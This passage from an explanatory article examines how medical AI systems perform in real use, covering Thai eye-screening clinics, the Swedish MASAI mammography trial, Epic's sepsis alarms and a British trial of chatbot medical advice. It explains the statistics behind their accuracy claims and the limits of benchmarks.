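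At first, a patient whose photographs the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Okolo (2020), in *AI in the "Real World"*, reports that these patients had to take more time off work and travel further from home, and that retaking photographs lengthened visits for nurses who were already overloaded. Some nurses believed the rejected pictures showed healthy eyes and resented the referral. Ng adds that the prospect of a hospital trip discouraged some patients from using the system.

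Beede's team changed the rule during the study so that eye specialists reviewed the ungradable pictures together with the patient's records before deciding whether the patient needed to travel. When the system worked, nurses could identify a positive case on the spot and refer the patient sooner. Beede described one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients alone, as "unstoppable" with the tool.

Observing clinics in this way works well for finding problems that nobody thought to measure. It could not show whether more or fewer people kept their sight, because there was no comparison group of clinics without the system. Okolo argues that nurses and patients could have prevented many of the problems if the developers had involved them before installation. That seems right for the lighting and the slow connections, which a visit with a camera and a laptop would have revealed.

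### High accuracy in a struggling service

A much larger study found the system about as good as specialists. Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, used it on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The study was prospective, meaning it was planned before the results were collected. For sight-threatening disease, the system's accuracy was 94.7% (95% confidence interval 93.0% to 96.2%). Its sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the regional retina specialists who checked each picture as a safeguard. Specificity was about 95% for both.

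Beede's team did its fieldwork alongside an accuracy study of this kind, so the good accuracy figures and the nurses' frustration probably come from much the same period. The findings are compatible because the accuracy study compared the system's decisions with those of expert graders, while Beede's team looked at what happened to the patients, including those for whom the system made no decision.

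Suppose 1,000 people come for screening and 100 of them have disease that threatens their sight. The system cannot grade the photographs of 200 people, among whom the disease is as common as in everyone else. If it performs on the other 800 as it did in the prospective study, it catches 73 of the 80 who have the disease and wrongly flags 33 of the 720 who do not, an accuracy of 95%. Under the original rule, the clinic also refers all 200 ungraded people. It therefore sends 213 people without the disease to a specialist, 180 of them because the system could not grade their photographs.

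In this example, a model that made half as many false alarms would spare about 17 people the trip, while halving the number of ungradable patients would spare about 86. A clinic in this position should probably put up curtains to darken the room before it looks for a better model.

In the study, 31.5% of patients received a referral for retinal disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) reports that the system rejected 8% to 39% of images in that study. If Thailand screened all 4.5 million people with diabetes and referred 31.5% of them, it would make about 1.4 million referrals, more than 900 for each ophthalmologist in the country.

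Yuan and Lee (2022) make a similar point in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary published with the prospective study. They accept the accuracy figures but call the benefits to care "implied but unproven". One of these benefits is that patients who get a result on the spot may be more likely to attend a referral. Even if they are, the specialist care they need may not be available.

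Evidence on some of these benefits has since appeared elsewhere. Retinal Physician describes a randomised trial among young people with diabetes in which everyone offered AI screening on the spot completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye-care provider. The effect is large but unsurprising, since the first group did not have to go anywhere. The outcome was having an examination, so this result does not show whether AI screening helps preserve sight.

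The same review shows why a health service should test products on its own photographs. In one comparison, seven retinal algorithms had sensitivities from 51% to 86% on images from 23,724 American veterans. Another comparison tested eight products with European regulatory clearance on about 200,000 screening visits in north-east London. All eight caught at least 95.8% of the most advanced cases, but they wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of people with no visible retinopathy. Across England's whole programme, the best of them would remove 77% of visits from the human grading queue and the worst 26%, a difference that a buyer could not learn from regulatory clearance.

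Google has since licensed its retinal model to partners in India and Thailand, and says the model has supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide. Brant, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* that few results from this routine use have been published.

### An earlier generation of mammography software

Breast screening had a similar experience earlier, with cruder software. Computer-aided detection marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, for the radiologist to look at again. DeepLearning.AI's *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions* dates these systems to the 1990s and 2000s. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first one in 1998. The evidence for these products came largely from reader studies, in which radiologists read past mammograms with known outcomes, with and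 without the software's marks. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid clinics extra for using the software, and within about a decade it was used on most American screening mammograms.

Studies of everyday practice found no clear benefit from computer-aided detection software. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) covered 43 American centres, seven of which adopted the software during the study. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth, with no clear increase in the cancers found. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) covered more than 600,000 mammograms. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations both with and without the software.

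Neither study assigned the software at random, so the centres that bought it may have differed from the rest. But Lehman and colleagues also compared the same radiologists' readings with and without it, and again found no benefit.

The rarity of cancer in screening may be part of the explanation. Suppose that software marks every cancer but also falsely marks half of all healthy mammograms. In a reader study where half of the women have cancer, two-thirds of the marked mammograms would show it. With the same software, only about 1% would in a screening programme where five women in 1,000 have cancer. Radiologists who see a hundred marked mammograms for each cancer will learn to dismiss the marks, as hospital staff do with alarms that are usually false. A reader study cannot show how people will respond after a year of false marks.

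### How the MASAI trial worked

Newer mammography software uses deep learning and is far more accurate, but accuracy alone does not show that it helps in a screening programme. Swedish researchers tested whether it does in a randomised trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

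Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, usually every 18 to 24 months. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to a version with AI support, and later excluded 19 from the analysis.

In the AI-supported group, the software first gave each mammogram a risk score. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and two read those with higher scores. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. The women noticed no difference, because the software was used only after they had left.

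Earlier reports from the trial had shown that screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group and took 44% less reading work. If the reduction came entirely from dropping second readings, nearly nine in ten mammograms in that group went to a single radiologist.

Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, so a higher detection rate does not necessarily benefit patients. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years of the last round. Either the radiologists missed these tumours, or the tumours grew too fast for screening to catch. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, so having fewer of them is better.

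The table combines the trial's published rates, the group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
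| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers compared everyone assigned to each procedure, so the result reflects the whole screening process, including how radiologists used the software. If the software had failed on many mammograms, or if radiologists had grown careless because of it, the extra missed cancers would have counted against the AI-supported group. The Thai accuracy figures would not account for similar failures.

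### "No worse" and "12% fewer"

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. Researchers use this design when a new method has some other advantage, in this case less work for radiologists, and they need to know that it doesn't make results unacceptably worse for patients. They decide in advance how much worse a result they would accept, which is called the margin. In MASAI the margin was 20%, so AI support would pass if the confidence interval for the ratio of the two interval cancer rates stayed below 1.20.

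The ratio is 1.55/1.76, or 0.88. With counts this small, the standard error of its logarithm is about √(1/82 + 1/93), or 0.152. Dividing and multiplying 0.88 by e^(1.96 × 0.152), or about 1.35, gives almost exactly the 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18 that Gommers and colleagues report.

The upper end is below 1.20, so AI support passed, though narrowly. If it raised the rate of interval cancers by 20%, a result this favourable would occur only about one time in fifty, which is firm evidence against an increase of that size or more. A true increase of 10% is harder to exclude, since it would produce such a result about one time in fourteen. "No worse" is therefore a fair summary only if it is understood to mean "not worse by 20% or more". Even at a ratio of 1.18, the absolute risk would be small, at roughly one extra interval cancer for every 3,000 women screened.

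The evidence for "12% fewer" interval cancers is much weaker. Lund University used that figure under the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases", but it rests on a difference of 11 women (82 versus 93). The standard error of that difference is about √(82 + 93), or 13, so chance could easily have produced it. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. If the true reduction is 12%, a new trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming it.

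The same caution applies to the university's report of 27% fewer cancers of aggressive subtypes, which comes from counts of 43 and 59. The difference is about 1.6 standard errors, which is suggestive but below the usual threshold of about two. Gommers and colleagues present these counts only descriptively.

The rise in sensitivity is better supported, since a difference that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time if AI support had no effect. But it needs some interpretation, because sensitivity here is the cancers found at screening divided by those cancers plus the interval cancers. In the AI-supported group, a sensitivity of 80.5% with 82 interval cancers implies that screening found about 338 cancers. In the other group, a sensitivity of 73.8% with 93 interval cancers implies about 262. The AI-supported group therefore had about 65 more cancers in total, even though random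 assignment should have given both groups nearly the same number of women with tumours.

Some of the extra tumours would have been found later anyway, and finding them earlier is the purpose of screening. Others might never have caused symptoms, and finding those is overdiagnosis, which leads to treatment that does no good. Both kinds raise the measured sensitivity, but earlier detection looks like the larger part here. According to Lund University, the additional cancers were mostly small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more often harmless. The next screening round should help show how much of the increase was earlier detection, because if AI support finds tumours earlier, fewer will be left to find in the AI-supported group.

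### Old software, new results

MASAI took place in one country and used one AI product and one manufacturer's mammography machines. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that the researchers acknowledged this limitation. The saving in work also depends on the Swedish practice of having two radiologists read each mammogram. In the United States, usually only one does, so there is no second reading to drop.

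When MASAI's final results came out, no other randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening had reported any, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. DeepLearning.AI describes a shorter study of Google's mammography system in clinics, in which the software had better sensitivity than the first human reader and statistically equivalent specificity. The researchers checked for cancer after three months, too soon to count the interval cancers that appear over two years.

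The first women joined MASAI in April 2021, and the final results appeared almost five years later, at the end of January 2026. A trial has to keep its software fixed so that its results apply to a known version. Developers release new versions in the meantime, so a hospital that buys AI support because of MASAI may get a program that no trial has tested. The new version is probably more accurate, but if it distributes risk scores differently, the old cut-off will send a different share of women to a single reader, and radiologists may trust its marks more or less.

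Hospitals could run each new version on the trial's stored mammograms, since they now know which women developed cancer. This would take days instead of years and would catch a badly placed cut-off. But the test would again be a benchmark, with no radiologists responding to the marks.

Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI support. In The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, Gommers says the results do not support replacing radiologists, because at least one still has to read each mammogram. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, wants studies of later screening rounds and of cost before AI support is widely used.

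The results so far don't cover deaths, which breast screening is meant to prevent. Interval cancers are a good proxy for deaths because women with these cancers tend to do worse. Measuring the effect on deaths directly would take a far larger trial or many more years of follow-up, and by then hospitals would have replaced the software from 2021.

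## Sepsis alarms in American hospitals

Hundreds of American hospitals adopted an AI alarm for sepsis without first testing it in a randomised trial like the Swedish one in mammography. The company that sold the alarm provided accuracy figures, but outside researchers later found much lower accuracy. A second version has done better in outside tests. However, those tests rely on hospital records, and doctors' and nurses' decisions affect the records in ways that can make an alarm look better or worse than it is.

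In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in an American hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. No single test confirms sepsis, and doctors often can't tell whether a patient is developing it, so an early warning could save lives.

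### Epic's first model

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems. Its first sepsis model is a logistic regression. It multiplies inputs such as vital signs, laboratory results and medications by fixed weights, adds the products and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes and alerts staff when it reaches a threshold the hospital chooses. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

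Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. Because AUROC does not depend on any threshold, a hospital can't work out from it how many alerts to expect or what share of them will be right (the positive predictive value). Those depend on the sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases the alarm flags), the specificity (the share of other patients it doesn't flag) and how common sepsis is.

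*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63 for the model across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, giving it a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Only 183 of the 843 patients it correctly flagged had not received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alarm might have sped up.

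Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave two reasons for the gap between the figures. Epic had counted whatever hospitals billed as sepsis, and hospitals bill inconsistently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria instead and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh thought Epic's definition of sepsis was the wrong one for patients and hospitals, though he did not accuse the company of a faulty analysis. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

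*Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), co-written by an Epic employee, had given an earlier sign that the alerts came late. At five Colorado hospitals, the model had an AUROC of 0.73 when billing codes were used to identify sepsis, compared with 0.62 for the hospitals' existing warning score. But it typically reached its threshold seven hours after staff had drawn blood for a first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that in two Houston emergency departments, half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after its onset.

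Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) report in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that the first model's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside studies. Differences between hospitals account for some of this range, but the studies also used different methods. The highest figure came from a study that used billing codes, and the lowest from one that counted only scores made before doctors had shown any suspicion of sepsis.

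### The second version and Bayes' rule

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own records. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the first version.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated the second version across 227,091 hospital and emergency visits in four health systems, each of which had retrained it. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. This time, the results supported Epic's reported range of 0.83 to 0.86.

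Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the sites by setting the alarm's threshold at each one to catch 60% of sepsis cases. The last row of the table can be calculated from the rows above it.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
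| Positive predictive value | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| The same for a single score, within four hours | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Flagged visits per 1,000 | about 190 | about 150 | about 80 | about 50 |

Even with this much better model, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis, depending on the site. Bayes' rule, which combines the accuracy of a test with how common the condition is, explains why:

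positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

For Michigan this gives (0.60 × 0.041) / (0.60 × 0.041 + 0.17 × 0.959), or 0.13. Out of 10,000 visits, 410 involve sepsis, and the alarm catches 246 of them. It also flags 17% of the other 9,590, which makes about 1,630 false alarms. False alarms outnumber correct ones because so few visits involve sepsis.

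MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland, had the best AUROC but a lower predictive value than the Oregon hospital. An alert at MetroHealth multiplies the odds of sepsis by 0.60/0.04, or 15, compared with 0.60/0.12, or 5, in Oregon. But MetroHealth's predictive value is still lower because sepsis is rarer there. The odds before any alert are about 1 to 55 at MetroHealth and 1 to 15 in Oregon. If sepsis were as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would be right.

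The Oregon alarm produces about 112 false alarms per 1,000 visits, compared with about 39 at MetroHealth, so it isn't necessarily the better one to work with. A hospital that judged its alarm by predictive value alone would miss this difference.

The high AUROC and the rarity of sepsis may also have a common cause. Many people visit an emergency department with minor problems such as a sprained ankle, and a model can easily rank them below a patient with sepsis. Each such visit makes sepsis rarer in the data and tends to raise the AUROC. Doctors need more help with the patients who are admitted, but the model did worse on them. Dutta and colleagues tested the second version at nine hospitals in and around Massachusetts and found an AUROC of 0.89 across all visits but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

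The figures for Michigan also leave out many of its sepsis patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour until the results of a standard blood count are available, so Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded the 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients who met the criteria within that hour without those results. A sensitivity of 60% among the rest means that the alarm gave advance warning for about 42% of all Michigan's sepsis cases. Ungradable photographs caused a similar problem in the Thai eye clinics.

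### Inputs that contain the doctor's opinion

The first model used antibiotic orders as inputs. A patient whose doctor has just ordered antibiotics for suspected sepsis is more likely to have it, so including the order improves the AUROC, but the doctor already suspects sepsis and learns nothing from the alert. This is label leakage, in which the inputs contain information about the answer that would not be available when the prediction is needed.

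Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, used 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan to measure how the first model's AUROC changed with the scores they included. It was 0.87 with all scores up to discharge, 0.62 with only the scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 when they also excluded scores from after the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. Jenna Wiens, who worked on the study, suspected that some of the data the model uses "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis", according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

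Leakage explains only part of the Epic model's last drop in AUROC. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that didn't use doctors' orders, and its AUROC dropped from 0.60 to 0.51 because less information is available early in a stay. The Epic model's AUROC dropped by about 0.06 more, which is a better estimate of the effect of leakage than the full 0.15.

The counting method probably lowered both models' figures too, because it used each patient's highest score before the cut-off. A patient with sepsis might have only a few hours of scores by then, while a patient who never received any of those orders had scores for the whole stay, and so more chances of a high one. The 0.47 therefore doesn't show that the model was worse than a coin toss. But at the hospital's usual threshold, the model flagged only a fifth of sepsis cases before doctors had acted, which is a poor result for an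 early warning system.

The second version depends less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong, Currey and colleagues moved the cut-off to the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, its AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. Dutta and colleagues, using the definition of sepsis on which they had trained the model, found no drop when the cut-off was an order for antibiotics or cultures. But the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the cut-off was the first lactate order.

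### Outcomes that depend on treatment

Both of these studies used Sepsis-3, a research definition. To apply it to hospital records, Wong, Currey and colleagues looked for worsening organ function together with a culture order and at least two doses of antibiotics. If nobody recognises a patient's infection and orders these, the patient counts as not having sepsis, and a correct alert counts as a false alarm.

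An alert can also create the outcome it predicts. Suppose a patient's kidneys are failing because of heart disease. The alarm goes off, a cautious doctor orders a culture and antibiotics, and the patient now meets the definition of sepsis, so the alert counts as correct.

When an alert prevents sepsis, the alarm's measured accuracy falls. Suppose that 100 patients are about to develop sepsis and the alarm flags 60. Doctors treat those 60 promptly, and 20 of them never develop organ damage. Those 20 benefited most from the alarm, but they are counted as false alarms. The records show 80 cases of sepsis, 40 of them flagged, so the measured sensitivity is 50% instead of 60%.

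Wong, Currey and colleagues note that alerts may have changed what doctors ordered and inflated the model's accuracy. They found that sepsis was about as common after the second version arrived as before, which is some reassurance. But the number of cases would also stay level if alerts created about as many as they prevented, and all four sites had already been using alerts from the first version. Running a model silently, with its scores hidden from staff, avoids the problem, but the four sites could not switch off their alerts for a test because they relied on them for patient care. Dutta and colleagues did run a model silently and obtained an AUROC within the range of the four live sites, so the alerts probably did not distort those figures much.

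The AUROC also depends on how sepsis is defined. In the same 198,494 visits, Dutta and colleagues counted 5,832 sepsis cases under Sepsis-3 (AUROC 0.89), 3,881 under a public health surveillance definition (0.85) and 2,366 under the definition Medicare uses to judge hospitals (0.94).

None of these definitions necessarily matches when a doctor would want to be warned. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. The median warning in Dutta and colleagues' test came 3.4 hours before onset. An alert that looks early in the data may therefore come after many clinicians would already have started treatment, although people reading about a case for a survey may be quicker to suspect sepsis than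 people on a busy ward.

### Counting patients or counting alerts

Each patient receives dozens or hundreds of scores, so researchers must decide what counts as one prediction. Most count each patient once, using the highest score. Tuttle and colleagues compared this method with counting each prediction separately, using data from 31,951 visits to three hospitals around Boston. The second version of the model had an AUROC of 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction. Its positive predictive value was 14.5% per patient and 4% per prediction, or 24 false alerts for every correct one.

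The per-patient method favours the model. For patients with sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so they did not count false alarms earlier in the stay. Patients without sepsis typically stayed less than five hours, compared with nearly seven days for patients with sepsis, so they had little time to trigger a false alarm.

Other studies found a smaller gap. Wong, Currey and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for individual scores over the next four hours. Their sites had retrained the model, while Tuttle and colleagues used the general version. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them. This prevents a model from getting a higher AUROC just by giving higher scores to new arrivals, which can happen when all hours are pooled because most sepsis in their data began within 12 hours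 of arrival.

Hospitals often mute an alarm for several hours after it goes off, to spare staff repeated alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They think early false alarms triggered mutes that silenced later, correct alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still wrong.

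Staff can also run out of time to respond to alarms. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) used Epic scores from 85,160 visits to eight New York hospitals to show that a model with a higher AUROC can produce a less effective alarm system when staff capacity is limited. AUROC summarises performance over every possible threshold, including ones that would flag half the patients. If a team can check only 20 patients a day, the better model is the one with more sepsis cases among its 20 highest-scoring patients, and that may be the model with the lower AUROC.

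### Whether patients fare better

Accuracy studies cannot show whether an alarm helps patients. A correct alert does no good if the doctor ignores it or has already started treatment, and a false one may lead to unnecessary antibiotics.

The most favourable mortality figure for Epic's model comes from *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool* (Cull, Brevetta and Gerac, 2023), a before-and-after study of the first version at one trauma centre. Among patients with a high score who had not yet received suitable antibiotics, mortality fell from 24.3% to 15.9% after the hospital switched on the alerts. The odds of dying of sepsis were 44% lower after adjustment for other factors. An Epic spokesperson cited that figure in response to Kamran and colleagues' findings, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*.

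Dutta and colleagues consider the study prone to bias because it identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who are looking harder for sepsis will record milder cases. If 24 of 100 recorded sepsis patients die, and the hospital then starts recording another 50 patients with mild cases, two of whom die, mortality falls from 24% to 17% (26 of 150) without anyone being saved. Care may also have been improving already. *Digital innovation in healthcare* examined 718,000 patients in English hospital groups and found lower odds of death in all of them after sepsis screening began. After adjusting for earlier trends, the improvement was significant in only two of the three groups that had introduced screening tools. Cull and colleagues describe their result as hypothesis-generating.

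*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence from a randomised trial at MetroHealth. The trial assigned 598 emergency patients either to standard care or to standard care plus a visible sepsis flag and a message to the emergency department's pharmacist. The alerts came from Epic's system, as ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports, and the version in use in 2019 was the first. Patients with the extra alerts received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the rest, and overall antibiotic use did not increase. The alert group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the rest.

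An extra day and a half out of hospital seems a large benefit from getting antibiotics 40 minutes sooner. The trial was small, and Epic's director of nursing told Healthcare IT News in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that it ended early because the new workflow was so effective. Stopping a trial when results look good tends to exaggerate the benefit. The pharmacist may also account for much of the improvement, since the trial did not test the flag alone. Still, the trial suggests that an alarm with mediocre accuracy can help if staff have a good way of responding to it. Kamran and colleagues cite another study of the same model that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

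Trials of other machine-learning alarms have also had mixed results. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a Thai trial in which 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with the alarm and about 60% without it. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML-Enabled Interventions* covers a trial in which researchers switched on septic shock alerts at different sites in random order. Early treatment was about equally common with the alerts (39.0%) and without them (38.9%).

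Wong, Currey and colleagues did not set out to measure the second version's effect on deaths, and they call for research on it. If 10% of sepsis patients die, a trial would need about 27,000 sepsis patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 9%. Their study included 7,401 such patients, over periods of two to seventeen months at four health systems. The 95 organisations using the second version could probably supply enough within a few months if they agreed to show the alerts for only a random half of their patients.

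## People using chatbots: medical advice, tutoring and laboratory work

A sepsis alarm helps only if a doctor or nurse acts on it. A chatbot depends on its user even more, because the user also decides what to type. Several randomised trials have compared people with and without a chatbot. In medicine and laboratory work, models with excellent written test scores gave their users little measurable help. Trials of AI tutors have found effects ranging from useful gains to sizeable losses.

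### Ten medical scenarios

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in Britain to imagine they were ill. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. They agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each scenario suggested. Participants had to choose a response and name the conditions they had considered.

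The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

The models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full text of a scenario, but people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition, which implies a rate of at most about 48%. All the groups chose the right kind of care about equally often, roughly 43% of the time. The models could offer less help with that choice, since they were right only 56.3% of the time when working alone.

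### Where the answers got lost

Some of the loss came from what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that left out important information. In nine of those, the user never added any more symptoms. One person with the gallstones scenario did not mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

The models also made mistakes. Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o advised that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The advice to lie down was dangerous even without the missing detail, because a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can be signs of meningitis. In another conversation, a model gave a British user the Australian emergency number.

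A relevant condition came up in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+. The average is about 26 percentage points lower than when the models worked alone.

An even larger loss, of at least 34 points, came between the conversation and the user's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

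The scoring probably exaggerates the overall drop from 94.9%. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favours long answers, and language models tend to give longer lists than people do. List length is less likely to explain why the control group outscored the chatbot users, because people wrote the lists in every group.

### Whether a cheaper test would have predicted the result

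Bean and colleagues also tested predictive validity directly, which few benchmark studies do. They took 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a widely used benchmark of medical licensing exam questions, and checked whether users did better on the scenarios where the model did better on the matching questions. The two sets of scores were largely unrelated. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

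Noise may explain part of this weak relationship. Only six of the questions were about tinnitus, and a model with 80% accuracy has a standard error of about 16 points on six questions. But it cannot explain why the models' exam scores were higher than their users' scores in 56 of 60 comparisons.

The other inexpensive test replaces the human user with a simulated one. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play a patient with no medical knowledge in a given scenario and consult each of the three models. They ran 300 of these conversations. The simulated patients did much better than the human participants, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right care 57.3% of the time.

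The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did. Where simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, people scored only two or three points higher. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated. A simulated patient has read the whole scenario and describes it in much the same way each time, so it does not reproduce the omissions and odd phrasings that caused problems for real users.

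Researchers continue to build tests of this kind, partly because the tests can measure skills that exam questions miss. *MentalHospital* (2026) tests how well a model conducts a psychiatric consultation in a virtual clinic. The strongest specialised medical model scored an average of 27 points below medical trainees on objective measures, although the best models received higher marks than experienced clinicians for expressing empathy. The test has better construct validity than a multiple-choice exam if the aim is to measure interviewing. The results from Britain are a reason to check whether its scores also predict anything about real patients.

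The British study also has problems of external validity. Its participants were not ill, and they received £2.25 for taking part. People in real pain know where it hurts without rereading a scenario and have a stronger reason to read the chatbot's answer carefully, but they may also be too frightened to think clearly. The scenarios covered common conditions, which people may already know something about. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced the three they tested.

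Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether people using them will do better. A model that asked more questions could recover some of the information people leave out. The larger loss came after the model had named a relevant condition, so more medical knowledge alone would not prevent it, though a clearer recommendation might.

### Microsoft's simulated cases

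Medical training does not seem to solve the problem, even though doctors know which symptoms to mention and which suggestions to take seriously. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

Microsoft's research on diagnosis compares doctors with an AI system, MAI-DxO, that works alone. King and Nori (2025) report in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. A panel of 21 American and British general physicians diagnosed 19.9% of the 304 cases, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*.

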